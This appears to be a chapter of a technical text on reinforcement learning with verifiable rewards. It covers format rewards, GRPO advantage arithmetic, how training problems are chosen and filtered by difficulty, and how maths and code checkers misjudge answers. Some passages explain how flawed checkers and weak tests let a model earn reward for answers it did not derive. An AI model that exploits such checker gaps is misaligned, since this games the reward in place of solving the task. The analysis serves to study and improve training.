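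A template only specifies a layout, whereas a format reward adds to the model's score for using it. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 and the required layout is worth 1, as in R1-Zero's equally weighted sum. A right answer in the required layout then scores 2, and a wrong answer in that layout scores 1. A right answer without the layout also scores 1, or 0 if the program can't find the answer. A wrong answer in the required layout therefore scores at least as much as a right answer without it.

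GRPO turns these scores into advantages by comparing attempts at the same question. The table shows these advantages for a hypothetical question with 16 attempts. One attempt is right and uses the tags, seven are wrong but use them, and eight are wrong and don't use them. The last column uses the weights from *Grounding Multimodal Reasoning with Evidence-Ablated Negatives* (2026), 0.9 for accuracy and 0.1 for format.

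| Attempt | Advantage, accuracy only | Advantage, accuracy 1 + format 1 | Advantage, accuracy 0.9 + format 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, with tags (1) | +3.87 | +2.36 | +3.79 |
| Wrong, with tags (7) | −0.26 | +0.72 | −0.03 |
| Wrong, without tags (8) | −0.26 | −0.92 | −0.45 |

With equal weights, training makes seven wrong attempts more likely, including any faulty reasoning in them. The smaller weight nearly removes this effect, but only because one attempt was right. If all 16 attempts are wrong and half use the tags, the rewards differ only in format. GRPO divides by their standard deviation, so the advantages are +1 and −1 whether the format reward is 1 point or 0.1. On the hardest questions, a small format reward therefore has the same influence as a large one.

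DeepSeek's team paid for the tags because they make the reasoning easier for people to interpret and analyse. Other format rewards pay for a way of working:

- In *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026), a reply earns its format point only if the reasoning section has at least 100 characters. The aim is to stop the model from writing a few words and going straight to the answer.
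- A sample program in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives 0.3 for an answer that the program can find and 0.2 for the word "Step" or "Therefore" anywhere in the reply. Of two right solutions, it prefers the one containing "Therefore".
- *Video-FLAIR* (2026) limits reasoning to 120 words in one mode and 600 in another. A reply can earn 0.5 for complying, but loses all of it if it runs to twice the limit.
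- In *EVA* (2026), a system that answers questions about videos, a model that calls a tool but then answers wrongly still gets 0.05. The developers kept the amount low because a random guess at their multiple-choice questions already succeeds 20% to 25% of the time.

All four rewards have the word "format" or "comply" in their names or descriptions, but to check the answer, a program would need only the rule that gives 0.3 for an answer it can find.

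Rewarding something besides success can still produce more success. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) compares three rewards for a model with 0.8 billion parameters learning to answer questions using a search tool: one for an exact match with the reference answer, partial credit for overlapping words, and partial credit plus a format reward. The exact-match reward gave the worst results with every random seed, even on exact-match accuracy. Partial credit alone reached the highest score, and adding the format reward made results more consistent across runs. The exact-match reward may have done worse because GRPO learns nothing from a question on which all attempts earn the same reward, which happens often when a weak model can earn only 0 or 1. The paper proposes this explanation but does not establish it.

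### Strict formats and weaker models

In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested R1-Zero's approach on ten base models with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters. Six were Qwen2.5 models, and the others were Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-Math-7B and two Mistral models. The problems came from MATH and from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. They were sorted into easy, medium and hard sets of about 8,000 each, and each model was given a set that matched its strength. A right answer earned 1 and a wrong one 0, with no reward for formatting.

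All ten models improved. On average across six tests, Llama-3.1-8B went from 10.6% to 22.0%, Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model from 27.6% to 49.6%, and the largest Qwen model from 45.9% to 61.9%.

The researchers then tried a stricter reward, which gave −1 to any reply that didn't put its answer in a box. Llama-3.1-8B could not follow the rule reliably at first. Its replies quickly grew longer while its accuracy stayed flat, and training collapsed. Qwen2.5-7B followed the rule from the start, but later in training its accuracy fell and its reasoning became much shorter.

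The arithmetic of this reward helps to explain Llama's failure. A wrong answer in a box scores 0, while a right answer outside one scores −1. Suppose a model attempts a question eight times, reaching the right answer without a box six times and boxing a wrong answer twice. GRPO gives each right attempt an advantage of −0.58 and each wrong one +1.73, so training makes sound reasoning less common. A model that already uses boxes rarely leaves a right answer unboxed, so this does not explain why Qwen2.5-7B's performance suffered later. Zeng and colleagues conclude that designers should keep answers checkable but otherwise leave the model free to explore.

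The researchers gave the stronger models a prompt in a chat layout that asked for a boxed answer. With such prompts, weaker models wrote a lot of irrelevant text early in training, which made training unstable. The researchers therefore gave them a simpler prompt, with the question, the word "Answer" and the sentence "Let's think step by step." Both prompts ask for step-by-step reasoning, so the experiments do not show whether any of the ten models would have adopted it without being told.

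Another way to teach a layout is to fine-tune the model on example replies before reinforcement learning. Zeng and colleagues tried this on the 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, using a general collection of instructions and replies, and then ran the same reinforcement learning. The best average score within 100 rounds of reinforcement learning was 49.6% with no fine-tuning, 48.2% after 10 steps, 44.6% after 20 and 33.5% after 2,000. Longer training might have narrowed the gap. The result fits DeepSeek's hypothesis that imitating people limits what a model tries.

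### Rewriting problems to have integer answers

A box marks where the answer is, but the checking program must still recognise a correct one. Answers to mathematics problems can be fractions, roots or whole formulas, and the same value can be written in many ways. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, reports that it is hard to write rules that read them all, and each misreading gives the model a wrong reward. Its dataset therefore contains about 17,000 problems selected or rewritten so that every answer is an integer, as in AIME. To rewrite a problem, a language model identified the form of the answer, reworded the problem, solved the new version and gave the integer answer.

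One of the team's examples asks for the smallest possible value of x, given that x and y are real numbers and

x² + y² − 22x − 16y + 113 = 0.

The original answer was 11 − 2√6. The rewritten problem gives the answer's form as k − m√n, where k, m and n are integers, and asks for k + m + n, so the new answer is 11 + 2 + 6 = 19.

The original answer is wrong as printed. Completing the squares gives (x − 11)² + (y − 8)² = 72, a circle with radius √72 = 6√2, so the smallest x is 11 − 6√2. The mistake doesn't change the integer answer, because 11 + 6 + 2 is also 19. A checker that compares integers would therefore reward both the correct solution and one that arrived at 11 − 2√6.

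The rewriting can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. The number 11 − 3√8 equals 11 − 6√2 and fits the stated form, but its three integers sum to 22 instead of 19. To earn the reward, the model has to simplify the root completely, a convention the problem does not mention. The new wording also gives away part of the solution, because a solver who knows that the answer is an integer minus a multiple of a square root can discard any approach that leads to something else.

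These defects are in one example, and the rewriting may still have removed far more errors than it introduced. The team reports that most of the rewritten problems were satisfactory. It lists how much each change to the training algorithm contributed as its 32-billion-parameter model's AIME score rose from 30% to 50%, but it reports no run with the original answers, so the benefit of integer answers is unmeasured. Some of that benefit may come from practice in the answer format AIME uses.

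### Guessing odds

The type of answer also determines how well a model can do without solving the problem. The table is for a model that guesses at random, with every possible answer equally likely. The last column is for 16 attempts, the number R1-Zero made at each question.

| Type of answer | Chance that one guess is right | Chance that at least one of 16 guesses is right |
|---|---|---|
| One of four options | 25% | 99% |
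| One of eight options | 12.5% | 88% |
| Integer from 0 to 999 | 0.1% | 1.6% |

When a question has four answer options, GRPO will almost always find a lucky guess to reinforce. If a model can work out the answer in only one attempt in ten, guessing is rewarded two and a half times as often as working it out. When the answer is an integer from 0 to 999, working it out is rewarded more often than guessing uniformly at random if it succeeds more than once in a thousand attempts. Real guesses can do better than uniform ones because answers are not spread evenly. For example, a sum such as k + m + n is usually small.

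Multiple-choice options also reward other shortcuts. A model that can rule out two of four options raises its chance of guessing correctly from 25% to 50% without deriving anything, and it can solve an equation by substituting each option. These habits help in exams but are of little use when no options are given. Requiring an integer answer leaves a model little to eliminate or try out, so it mostly rewards calculation.

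*FEVO* (2025), which trains models on finance, turned multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones, sometimes making several new questions from the options of one. In *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026) argue that this wastes the information that experts put into the wrong options. They found that convincing wrong options reduce guessing enough for RLVR to work even with two options. A blind guess is right half the time, but a model that works out the answer is right more often, and this difference is enough for training with GRPO.

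*Asking like Socrates* (2025) compares free-form and multiple-choice answers to questions about satellite and aerial images. With free-form answers, the reward rose slowly and swung widely during training, while multiple-choice versions of the same questions gave a smooth rise and better scores. Multiple-choice answers are easier to guess, but more reliable grading may have outweighed this, since a program can grade a letter without error but may misjudge a short description.

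### Whether a format only makes success readable

One defence of these rules is that a machine has to read the answer. *DUET* (2026) calls the template "the verifier's anchor". In mathematics, the checker compares the last boxed expression with the reference answer, and in programming it runs the tests on the final block of code. On this view, the format is part of the specification of success, like an examiner's rule that candidates must write their answers on the dotted line.

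The defence holds for the box itself, but it does not justify a separate reward for using it. In *InftyThink+* (2026), the model reasons over several rounds, and a program has to read each reply to build the next prompt. A reply in the wrong format breaks the process and earns little or no task reward. The developers therefore considered a format reward largely redundant and worried that it would favour matching the template over better reasoning. The results of Zeng and colleagues support this view, since all ten models improved without a format reward and the format penalty did harm.

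The template experiments partly support the defence. The smaller Qwen model reached a similar score with all three prompts when trained on suitable problems, so the template mostly changed where training started and which problems were enough to reach that score. The scores do not show whether the three versions also ended up reasoning the same way.

The instruction to reason first is harder to justify as a way to make answers readable to the checker. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) contains prompts for two kinds of RLVR run. One closely follows R1-Zero's template, and the other tells the model to answer directly, without any preamble, explanation or reasoning. Both ask for the answer inside the same pair of tags, so the same program can grade either reply equally well. People included the instruction to reason because they expected reasoning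 to help.

The rule for reading an answer can also favour a method. In the language-model experiments of *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* (2026), which use DAPO's integer problems, the checker looks for the answer only in the last 300 characters of a reply. A model that gives the right answer at once and then explains it at length earns nothing. For long replies, the rule therefore favours answering after most of the reasoning, though a reply containing only the answer would also pass.

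## Choosing the training problems

The same template and checking rule apply to every problem, but the problems differ in how much a model can learn from them and which methods they favour. Simple arithmetic shows both effects in GRPO.

### Pass rates and learning

A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that the checker accepts. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and a share p of the attempts in a group are right. The mean reward is then p and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so GRPO gives each right attempt the advantage

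(1 − p) / √(p(1 − p)) = √((1 − p)/p)

and each wrong attempt −√(p/(1 − p)). One success in 16 gives √15, which is the +3.87 in the earlier table for R1-Zero. A group of 16 contains 16p right attempts, so together they receive 16√(p(1 − p)). This total is 3.9 when one attempt or 15 attempts are right, 6.9 when 4 or 12 are right, and 8 when half are right. A lone success gets the strongest push of any single attempt, but a problem that the model solves half the time has the most influence overall.

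The total is zero at p = 0 and p = 1, and a model that solves a problem only occasionally will often produce a group with no successes. The table shows the chance that 16 attempts include at least one right answer and at least one wrong one.

| Pass rate | Chance that a group of 16 is mixed | Average number of groups until one is mixed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 63 |
| 1% | 14.9% | 6.7 |
| 5% | 56.0% | 1.8 |
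| 20% | 97.2% | 1.03 |
| 50% | over 99.9% | 1.00 |
| 80% | 97.2% | 1.03 |
| 99% | 14.9% | 6.7 |

R1-Zero went through its problems about 1.6 times, so a problem that it could solve only once in a thousand attempts would most likely have contributed nothing. But practice on other problems can raise pass rates, so a problem that is too hard at first may become useful later in the run. The order of the problems therefore matters as well as which ones are chosen.

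The choice of problems can also favour one method over another. Suppose a model uses a quick method in 12 of its 16 attempts and a careful method in the other 4. On an easy problem, each method succeeds three times in four. On a harder one, the quick method always fails and the careful method succeeds half the time. The table shows the total advantage that GRPO assigns to each method's attempts.

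| Method | Attempts | Easy problem: right answers | Easy problem: sum of advantages | Harder problem: right answers | Harder problem: sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 12 | 9 | 0 | 0 | −4.5 |
| Careful | 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 | +4.5 |

Training on the easy problem does not change the balance between the two methods, but training on the harder problem shifts it towards careful work, even though the reward and the checker are the same. A developer who drops the easy problem and keeps the harder one therefore favours careful work without grading it.

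The exact size of the advantages seems to matter less than the fact that they are zero when every attempt at a problem succeeds or every attempt fails. *Magistral* (2025), a report by the French company Mistral on its first reasoning models, compares three ways of calculating them: dividing by the standard deviation of each group, dividing by that of a larger batch, and not dividing at all. The team saw no significant difference in scores or reply length. In all three versions, a group with identical rewards has no effect, and Mistral discards such groups.

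### Filtering by difficulty

According to Lambert, many developers prepare for a large training run by keeping only the problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time. Within this range, almost every group of 16 attempts at a problem includes both correct and incorrect answers. Some developers also filter during training, or save the harder problems for later.

Filtering questions by pass rate can keep four-option questions that the model can only guess at, because a pass rate doesn't show how the model got its right answers. Developers therefore need another way to remove questions that reward guessing. Mistral's team rewrote multiple-choice questions as open ones, expecting this to make the questions harder and the answers easier to check reliably.

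The same team collected about 699,000 mathematics problems. It removed incomplete problems, proofs, questions with several parts and problems whose answers a program could not verify, which left 501,000. Filtering for difficulty then left 38,000, about 5% of the original collection.

The team filtered problems by difficulty in two rounds. First, an earlier model, Mistral Large 2, wrote 16 solutions to each problem, and the team dropped the problems it never solved or solved most of the time. The team used the remaining problems to train a 24-billion-parameter model solely to grade problems for the second round. This stronger model attempted the whole original collection, again 16 times per problem, and the team dropped the easiest problems and those it never solved. The team argues that a single round would have discarded many valuable problems, because the weaker model's failures would have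 made them look impossible.

Mistral also removed problems on which most of the 16 answers agreed with one another but not with the reference answer. The team took this as a sign that the reference answer was wrong, which would make the checker penalise correct answers. But a sound problem can produce the same pattern if it invites a mistake that most attempts make. Such problems reward checking, so removing them would weaken the incentive to check. Mistral does not report how many sound problems this filter removed.

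Selection continued after training began. As the model improved, the team added harder problems it had held back and removed problems the model now always solved. It also raised the length a reply could reach without a penalty from 16,000 tokens to 24,000 and then to 32,000. The larger of the two models, Magistral Medium, went from 26.8% to 73.6% on AIME 2024. Unlike R1-Zero, it started from a model that had already learned to follow instructions. Mistral's comparison experiments do not isolate what the filtering contributed.

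Another approach compares two models. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) measures how often a weak model and a strong one solve each problem. In mathematics, it drops a problem if the strong model solves it at least 75% of the time and leads the weak model by no more than 6 attempts in 16. In science, where both the data and the checking are less reliable, it drops every problem on which the lead is less than half of the attempts. If the strong model solves a problem 12 times in 16 and the weak model solves it 5 times, the problem would be kept in mathematics but dropped in science.

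A large lead for the strong model suggests that its right answers come from greater ability rather than luck, and so that there is something to learn from the problem. It does not show what the strong model did differently. Selecting problems this way also depends on models other than the one in training. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares filtering of this kind, done once before training, with filtering during training, which can follow the learner's own pass rates.

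### How many problems, and how varied

In *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025), Hu, Zhang and colleagues at the Chinese company StepFun and Tsinghua University argue for large and varied collections of training problems. They gathered about 129,000 problems from contests, public datasets and programs that generate reasoning puzzles. They left out multiple-choice questions, proofs, and problems that a language model solved too often or never. They then trained base models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family with an outcome reward of 1 or 0.

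The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, trained for 1,100 steps of 128 problems each, or roughly one pass through the collection. The team then picked about 13,000 problems that the model had solved fewer than 4 times in 64 attempts, and trained on these alone for another 100 steps. For a hard problem with a pass rate of 1%, making 64 attempts instead of 16 raises the chance of at least one success from 15% to 47%.

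The team used PPO, which can learn slightly more than GRPO from problems with a pass rate of zero. If an attempt fails after PPO's second network predicted success, PPO makes that attempt less likely, even if every other attempt failed too. The team still removed problems with a pass rate of zero.

On AIME 2024 the model scored 48.1%, compared with 47.0% for a model that DeepSeek had trained from the same base model, and it needed about a tenth of the training steps. In a separate comparison, a model trained only on the 7,500 training problems of the MATH benchmark soon stopped improving, while one trained on 57,000 problems improved steadily. The larger collection also came from more sources, so the gains could have come from the number of problems, their variety, or both. More variety did not always help, since training was more stable and the final model better when the team used only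 English problems than when it included Chinese ones.

Hu and colleagues cite Sutton's bitter lesson and attribute their results to the scale of the data, the model and the training, not to complicated design. Their training algorithm and reward were indeed simple, but choosing the data took a good deal of judgement. People had written most of the problems for contests and courses, so scaling up the data meant using more of what people had already judged worth asking. The team chose among these problems by source, kind of answer and difficulty, then went back for the ones that were hardest for the model.

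Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the smaller Qwen mathematics model from the template experiments, on a single problem. Each training step used 128 copies of the problem, with eight attempts per copy. The model's accuracy on 500 test problems from MATH rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on a set of 1,209 problems that included this one produced the same accuracy. Average accuracy over six tests was 35.7% with one training problem, 35.9% with the 1,209 and 36.7% with the 7,500 problems of the MATH training set. The model was already solving its one training problem almost every time before step 100, but its test scores kept rising for well over a thousand steps.

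Another problem that worked about as well asks for the speed of the wind. The pressure on a sail varies as its area and the cube of the wind's speed, P = kAV³. A wind of 8 miles per hour puts 4 pounds of pressure on 2 square feet, so k = 1/256. For a pressure of 32 pounds on 4 square feet, V³ = 2,048 and V is about 12.7, but the dataset's reference answer is 12.8. Before any training, the model answered 12.7 in 57.8% of its attempts and 12.8 in only 6.3%. The problem was easy but had the pass rate of a hard one, and most of the answers GRPO penalised at the start were correct. Changing the reference answer to 12.7 made little difference to the test scores.

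The choice of problem still had some effect. Wang and colleagues ranked the 1,209 problems by how much the model's accuracy on each one varied during 500 steps of training on all of them. They then trained separately on each of 14 problems from the top, middle and bottom of the ranking.

| Single training problem | Best accuracy on 500 MATH problems |
|---|---|
| None | 36.0% |
| The 12 problems that the model could solve at least sometimes | 64.0% to 74.4% |
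| A problem with a wrong reference answer | 54.0% |
| A problem that was too difficult | 45.0% |
| All 1,209 problems | 75.2% |

Training on any one of the 12 solvable problems gave at least 28 of the 39 points gained by training on the full set. Problems near the bottom of the ranking did about as well as most of those near the top. A larger Qwen model averaged 42.5% over the six tests after training on 16 problems from the top of the ranking, 40.2% after training on 16 random ones and 42.8% after training on all 1,209. These differences are small compared with the gain over the base model, which averaged 22.4%. Training on either of the two problems that gave the model almost no reward still added 18 and 9 points, respectively, so part of the gain in every case must have come from something other than the choice of problem.

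This result suggests that careful selection matters less than Mistral's filters would imply, at least for models like these. Much of the gain may come from abilities that the Qwen mathematics models already had, as the template experiments suggested. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which is not a specialised mathematics model, gained only 1.5 points on average from training on one problem and 2.3 from the full set. Replies were also limited to 3,072 tokens, which left little room for the long reasoning that a large, difficult collection might encourage.

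*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) draws a different conclusion from training on one problem. Training on a single well-chosen mathematics problem improved performance in physics, chemistry and biology. Training on a problem that the developers built to combine several subjects and a wider range of skills worked better than training on any natural problem they tried or on larger datasets. The developers suggest that the skills a problem requires may matter more than the number of problems. If so, a developer can use fewer problems by designing each one more carefully, which makes human design a larger part of the training set.

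### Models that write their own problems

Several teams have tried to remove people from the choice of training problems. In *Absolute Zero*, the best-known attempt, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a language model write the problems it then learned to solve. They compare this to AlphaZero's play against itself and describe the training as using no external data.

Every problem consists of a program p, an input i and the output o that the program produces from it. The model sees two of these and has to work out the third, which gives three types of task:

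- In deduction, the model gets the program and the input and predicts the output.
- In abduction, it gets the program and the output and looks for an input that would produce it. Any input that works counts as right.
- In induction, it gets half of a set of inputs and outputs, together with a short description, and writes a program that also handles the other half. Holding back half of the examples discourages programs that merely list the answers.

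To write a new deduction or abduction task, the model sees some of its earlier tasks and a request to produce something different. It writes a program and an input, and a Python interpreter runs them to get the output. The interpreter rejects a program that crashes or uses certain packages, and it runs each program twice to check that the output stays the same. The model then attempts the task several times, and its pass rate determines the reward for having written it:

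reward for the task = 0 if the pass rate is 0 or 1, and 1 − pass rate otherwise.

With eight attempts, a task that the model solves once earns 0.875, one solved four times earns 0.5, and one solved seven times earns 0.125. Zhao and colleagues describe this rule as favouring moderate difficulty, but the formula gives the highest reward to the hardest tasks that the model can still solve. They have in effect turned the difficulty filter into a reward, so the model searches for suitable tasks itself.

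The table compares models that started from the same two 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. The scores are averages over three coding tests and six mathematics tests.

| Starting model | Training problems | Coding | Mathematics | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 52.0% | 27.5% | 39.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57,000 from people's collections | 55.6% | 41.6% | 48.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Written by the model | 55.2% | 38.4% | 46.8% |
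| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | None | 56.6% | 23.9% | 40.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 22,000 curated coding problems | 60.0% | 28.5% | 44.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | Written by the model | 61.6% | 39.1% | 50.4% |

Zhao and colleagues emphasise the last row, where their model beats the best earlier one by 1.8 points. Hu and colleagues trained that earlier model from plain Qwen2.5-7B. From the same starting point, problems that people had collected led to a better result than tasks the model wrote itself, mainly in mathematics. Self-written tasks clearly helped the coding version, which gained 15 points in mathematics even though the tasks were entirely about code. However, Alibaba's instruction-following version of Qwen2.5-7B averages 46.7%, about the same as the plain model after it trained on its own tasks.

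People still made many of the decisions. Zhao and colleagues chose programs as the subject, defined the three task types, wrote the prompts, set the rules for a valid program and designed both rewards. They gave the model one program to start from, which returns its input, though they say the model could have managed without it. They also made the reward depend on format, giving −1 for a reply in the wrong format and −0.5 for a wrong answer in the right format.

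In Zhao and colleagues' experiments on the plain Qwen model, the average was 46.8% with all three task types and 43.3% with only deduction. When the model was trained to solve the tasks it wrote but not to write better ones, the average was 45.4%. So using all three task types, which people chose, added 3.5 points, while training the model to write better tasks added 1.4. Both differences are small, but they suggest that the model's freedom to choose problems mattered less than the range of problems people let it choose from. Zhao and colleagues mention that a future system might learn to set that range too.

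He, Weir and colleagues (2026) automate a different part of the work in *RESYN*, a paper from Carnegie Mellon University and Amazon. Their system, ReSyn, uses a language model to write families of puzzles, which they call environments. Each family has code to generate puzzles at five levels of difficulty, turn them into questions, and check the replies. The process begins with about 100 keywords. A language model suggested some of them after seeing sample problems from two collections of reasoning tests. People added others about algorithms and data structures, which they had found to produce good puzzles, and removed topics that a program could not easily check.

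Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet then wrote eight environments for each keyword and also judged them. An environment had to meet at least one of two main criteria: its checker could verify a solution without a stored answer, or a program could solve the puzzle efficiently while solving it by hand was difficult. The team then had the model attempt the puzzles and kept only the environments in which its success fell as the stated difficulty rose. This removed trivial or impossible environments. Of roughly 800 environments, 418 survived, and the team generated 16,000 training puzzles from them.

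In one of these puzzles, the solver starts at the top left of a grid of numbers and moves only right or down to reach the bottom right. The goal is to find the route whose numbers have the smallest sum.

| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 9 |
| 1 | 4 | 7 | 2 |

A solver who always moves to the neighbouring square with the smaller number follows 2, 5, 1, 6, 2, 7, 2, for a total of 25. The route with the lowest total goes down the left side first, along 2, 5, 3, 1, 4, 7, 2, and adds up to 24. The checker computes the lowest total with a short program and accepts only that number. The reward doesn't specify a method, but the obvious shortcut fails on this grid, so comparing whole routes earns more reward.

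After training on these puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score rose from 65.9% to 75.2% on Big-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, from 82.3% to 91.4% on grade-school mathematics problems, and from 9.8% to 14.0% on AIME 2024. A model trained on a smaller, hand-made set of puzzle types scored 66.5% on Big-Bench Hard and 10.0% on AIME. He and colleagues found that spreading the same number of puzzles over more environments improved the results considerably, which supports Hu and colleagues' view that variety matters.

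Big-Bench Hard was one of the two collections that the keywords came from. He and colleagues point out that phrases of one or two words are unlikely to leak answers. But such phrases can still direct the training towards the kinds of reasoning in that test, so the gains in mathematics are better evidence of general improvement. Automation has also changed where the human knowledge comes from. Claude, which was trained on a large amount of human writing, now designs each puzzle instead of a person, using topics and criteria that people supplied.

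### Domain, difficulty and skill

Depending on what the developer chooses, the selection of training problems may only specify which successes matter, or it may act as a curriculum, which contains knowledge about how to learn.

Of the choices about training problems, the choice of domain comes closest to specifying success. A developer who wants a model that writes good code gives it coding problems. But training in one domain can also teach skills used in another. Mistral trained one 24-billion-parameter model only on mathematics and another only on code.

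| Training | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench, a coding test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2% | 22.7% |
| Mathematics only | 62.5% | 38.3% |
| Code only | 49.7% | 42.7% |

Each model did best in the subject it was trained on, but training on mathematics alone produced more than three quarters of the coding gain that training on code did. A developer may therefore choose a subject partly to improve a model's performance in others. Contests are attractive because they supply many hard questions whose answers a program can check, even though few people need those answers.

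Filtering problems by difficulty, by contrast, relies on knowledge of how to learn. A problem that a model solves half the time is no more important than one it always or never solves, and a stronger model would need a different selection from the same collection. The filter follows largely from the arithmetic of GRPO, and a program can apply it without understanding any mathematics, as the reward in *Absolute Zero* does. In that respect, it resembles the general methods that Sutton wants designers to build in. It can still favour a way of working, as the made-up example of the quick and careful methods shows, but the developer doesn't need to know which one.

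Choosing puzzles that target a skill comes closest to supplying knowledge of method, because the puzzles are valuable only as practice. Nobody needs the best route through a random grid, and the program that checks the answer can also find it. ReSyn's second criterion selects puzzles that a computer can solve easily for this reason. The cipher and deduction puzzles in R1-Zero's training data are also easy for a computer and valuable only as practice.

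It is less certain how well people can target a skill in this way. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, a model trained on a single number theory problem scored 66.1% on the test's number theory questions, while one trained on a single precalculus problem scored 82.3% on the same questions. They conclude that a problem's subject does not reliably predict what a model will gain from training on it.

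## Checkers that decide what is correct

The pass rates developers use to select problems depend on the checker as well as the model. A problem can look impossible because the checker can't read the model's correct answers, or easy because the checker accepts a shortcut that doesn't solve it. RLVR has no other source of information about success, so the model learns to produce whatever the checker accepts, even when the checker is wrong.

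### How a maths checker compares answers

A maths checker first finds the model's answer, usually in the last box of the reply. It then removes spacing and typesetting commands, turns the answer and the reference into mathematical expressions, and compares them. Comparing only the characters would reject 11 − √72 when the reference answer is 11 − 6√2, although the two are equal. An algebra library can subtract one from the other and get zero. DeepSeek used such a library, SymPy, when it selected example solutions for R1.

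A fault at any stage of checking can keep a correct answer from being rewarded. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a guide based on the author's own training runs, lists the answer-extraction program among the first things to check when the reward stays at zero. The reward is zero whether the model solves no problems or the program fails to extract any answers.

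Comparing answers is also difficult because many are not formulas. "All numbers greater than 3", x > 3 and the interval (3, ∞) mean the same thing, and a checker has to recognize all three as equivalent. Some checkers accept decimals close enough to the reference, which lets rounded answers pass but also some that the model never derived. In the circle problem rewritten for DAPO, the exact answer, 11 − 6√2, is about 2.515. A checker that allowed a 1% error would accept 2.5, which a solver could read off a careful sketch. A tighter limit would reject that estimate, along with properly derived answers that had been rounded.

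### How often a checker rejects right answers

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how often a checker's rejections were wrong. They had a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters attempt each of more than 250,000 problems four times, and marked the attempts with Prime Verifier, a widely used rule-based checker. It rejected about 226,000 attempts that had a boxed answer. Two other language models agreed that about 87,000 of these, or 38.5%, were right. The researchers read 200 of the 87,000 and found one that the models had misjudged.

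This figure is a share of the rejected responses, though the abstract of *TinyV* loosely gives it as a share of all the model's responses. The model made four attempts at each of more than 250,000 problems, over a million in total, so the checker wrongly rejected fewer than 9% of them. The share of rejections that were wrong also varied with the source of the problems, and was more than half for a collection of Chinese school problems. The most common cause was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, followed by differences in formatting and then in notation, such as an interval in place of an inequality.

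These errors do more than slow training, because GRPO compares attempts with one another. Suppose a model attempts a question eight times and gets it right four times, but two of the correct attempts write the answer as an interval and the checker recognises only the inequality.

| Attempt | Advantage, perfect checker | Advantage, checker that misses intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Right, written as an inequality (2) | +1.00 | +1.73 |
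| Right, written as an interval (2) | +1.00 | −0.58 |
| Wrong (4) | −1.00 | −0.58 |

The faulty checker lowers the probability of two sound solutions as much as that of the wrong ones. It effectively enforces a format rule that nobody wrote down, so the model can learn to use inequalities without being told to. If all the correct attempts write the answer as an interval, every reward is zero and the question has no effect on the model.

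Xu and colleagues found the same pattern in real training runs. They trained two Qwen models with GRPO on 5,000 difficult questions, with eight attempts at each, and compared the checker's decisions with those of the language models. On average, the checker wrongly rejected about 20% of attempts. Early in training, it marked all eight attempts wrong for 50% of the questions, but the language models did so for only 35%. So 15% of the questions taught the model nothing even though it had solved them at least once. The 20% may be too high for other training sets, because the team chose questions with low pass rates, and wrongly rejecting right answers lowers the pass rate.

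The proposed remedy is a small language model, TinyV, that rechecks every answer the rules reject. It adds about 6% to the computation needed for training. Qwen2.5-7B scored 68.7% with TinyV and 58.6% without it on 250 questions that the team had collected because their answers are hard to check. On MATH, the scores were 73.4% and 72.4%. On two other sets of contest problems, TinyV brought a gain of less than a point on one and a loss of slightly more than a point on the other. Most of the benefit appeared on the kind of questions that the old checker misjudged.

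A third version of the model, trained with the ordinary checker on a different collection whose answers were all easy to check, scored only 53.0% on the 250 questions. The two collections differ in other ways too, but the result suggests that developers who avoid checking errors by keeping only questions with simple answers, such as integers, may leave the model unprepared for other kinds of answers.

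TinyV can only turn a rejection into an acceptance. It therefore cannot catch wrong answers that the rules accept, and it can add to them by mistakenly accepting answers that the rules correctly rejected.

### How a code checker runs tests

A code checker runs the program and checks the results, so it does not need to recognise the right answer in many forms. For a contest problem, it runs the program on a series of inputs, compares each output with the expected one, and usually stops the program if it takes too long. The program earns the reward if it passes every test.

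For a bug in a real software project, the checker applies the model's change to the code and runs two sets of tests. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. The other set passes on the old code and should still pass afterwards, to check that the change has not broken anything else. The model normally does not see either set.

Tests can check only the cases that someone thought to include. For example, a program meant to find the largest number in a list might start with a best value of 0 and replace it whenever it meets a larger number. It passes if every test list contains a positive number, but it returns 0 for the list −5, −2, −9. Tests also reject correct programs when they accept only one of several valid outputs. If a problem asks for any shortest route between two towns, a test that stores a single route will reject a different route of the same length.

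### Time limits

A checker can also tell programs apart by their running time. Suppose a problem asks whether any two of 100,000 numbers are equal. One program compares each number with every other, which takes about 100,000 × 100,000, or 10 billion, steps. Another sorts the numbers first, which puts equal ones side by side, and then compares neighbours. Sorting n numbers takes roughly n log₂ n steps, here 100,000 × 16.6, or about 1.7 million.

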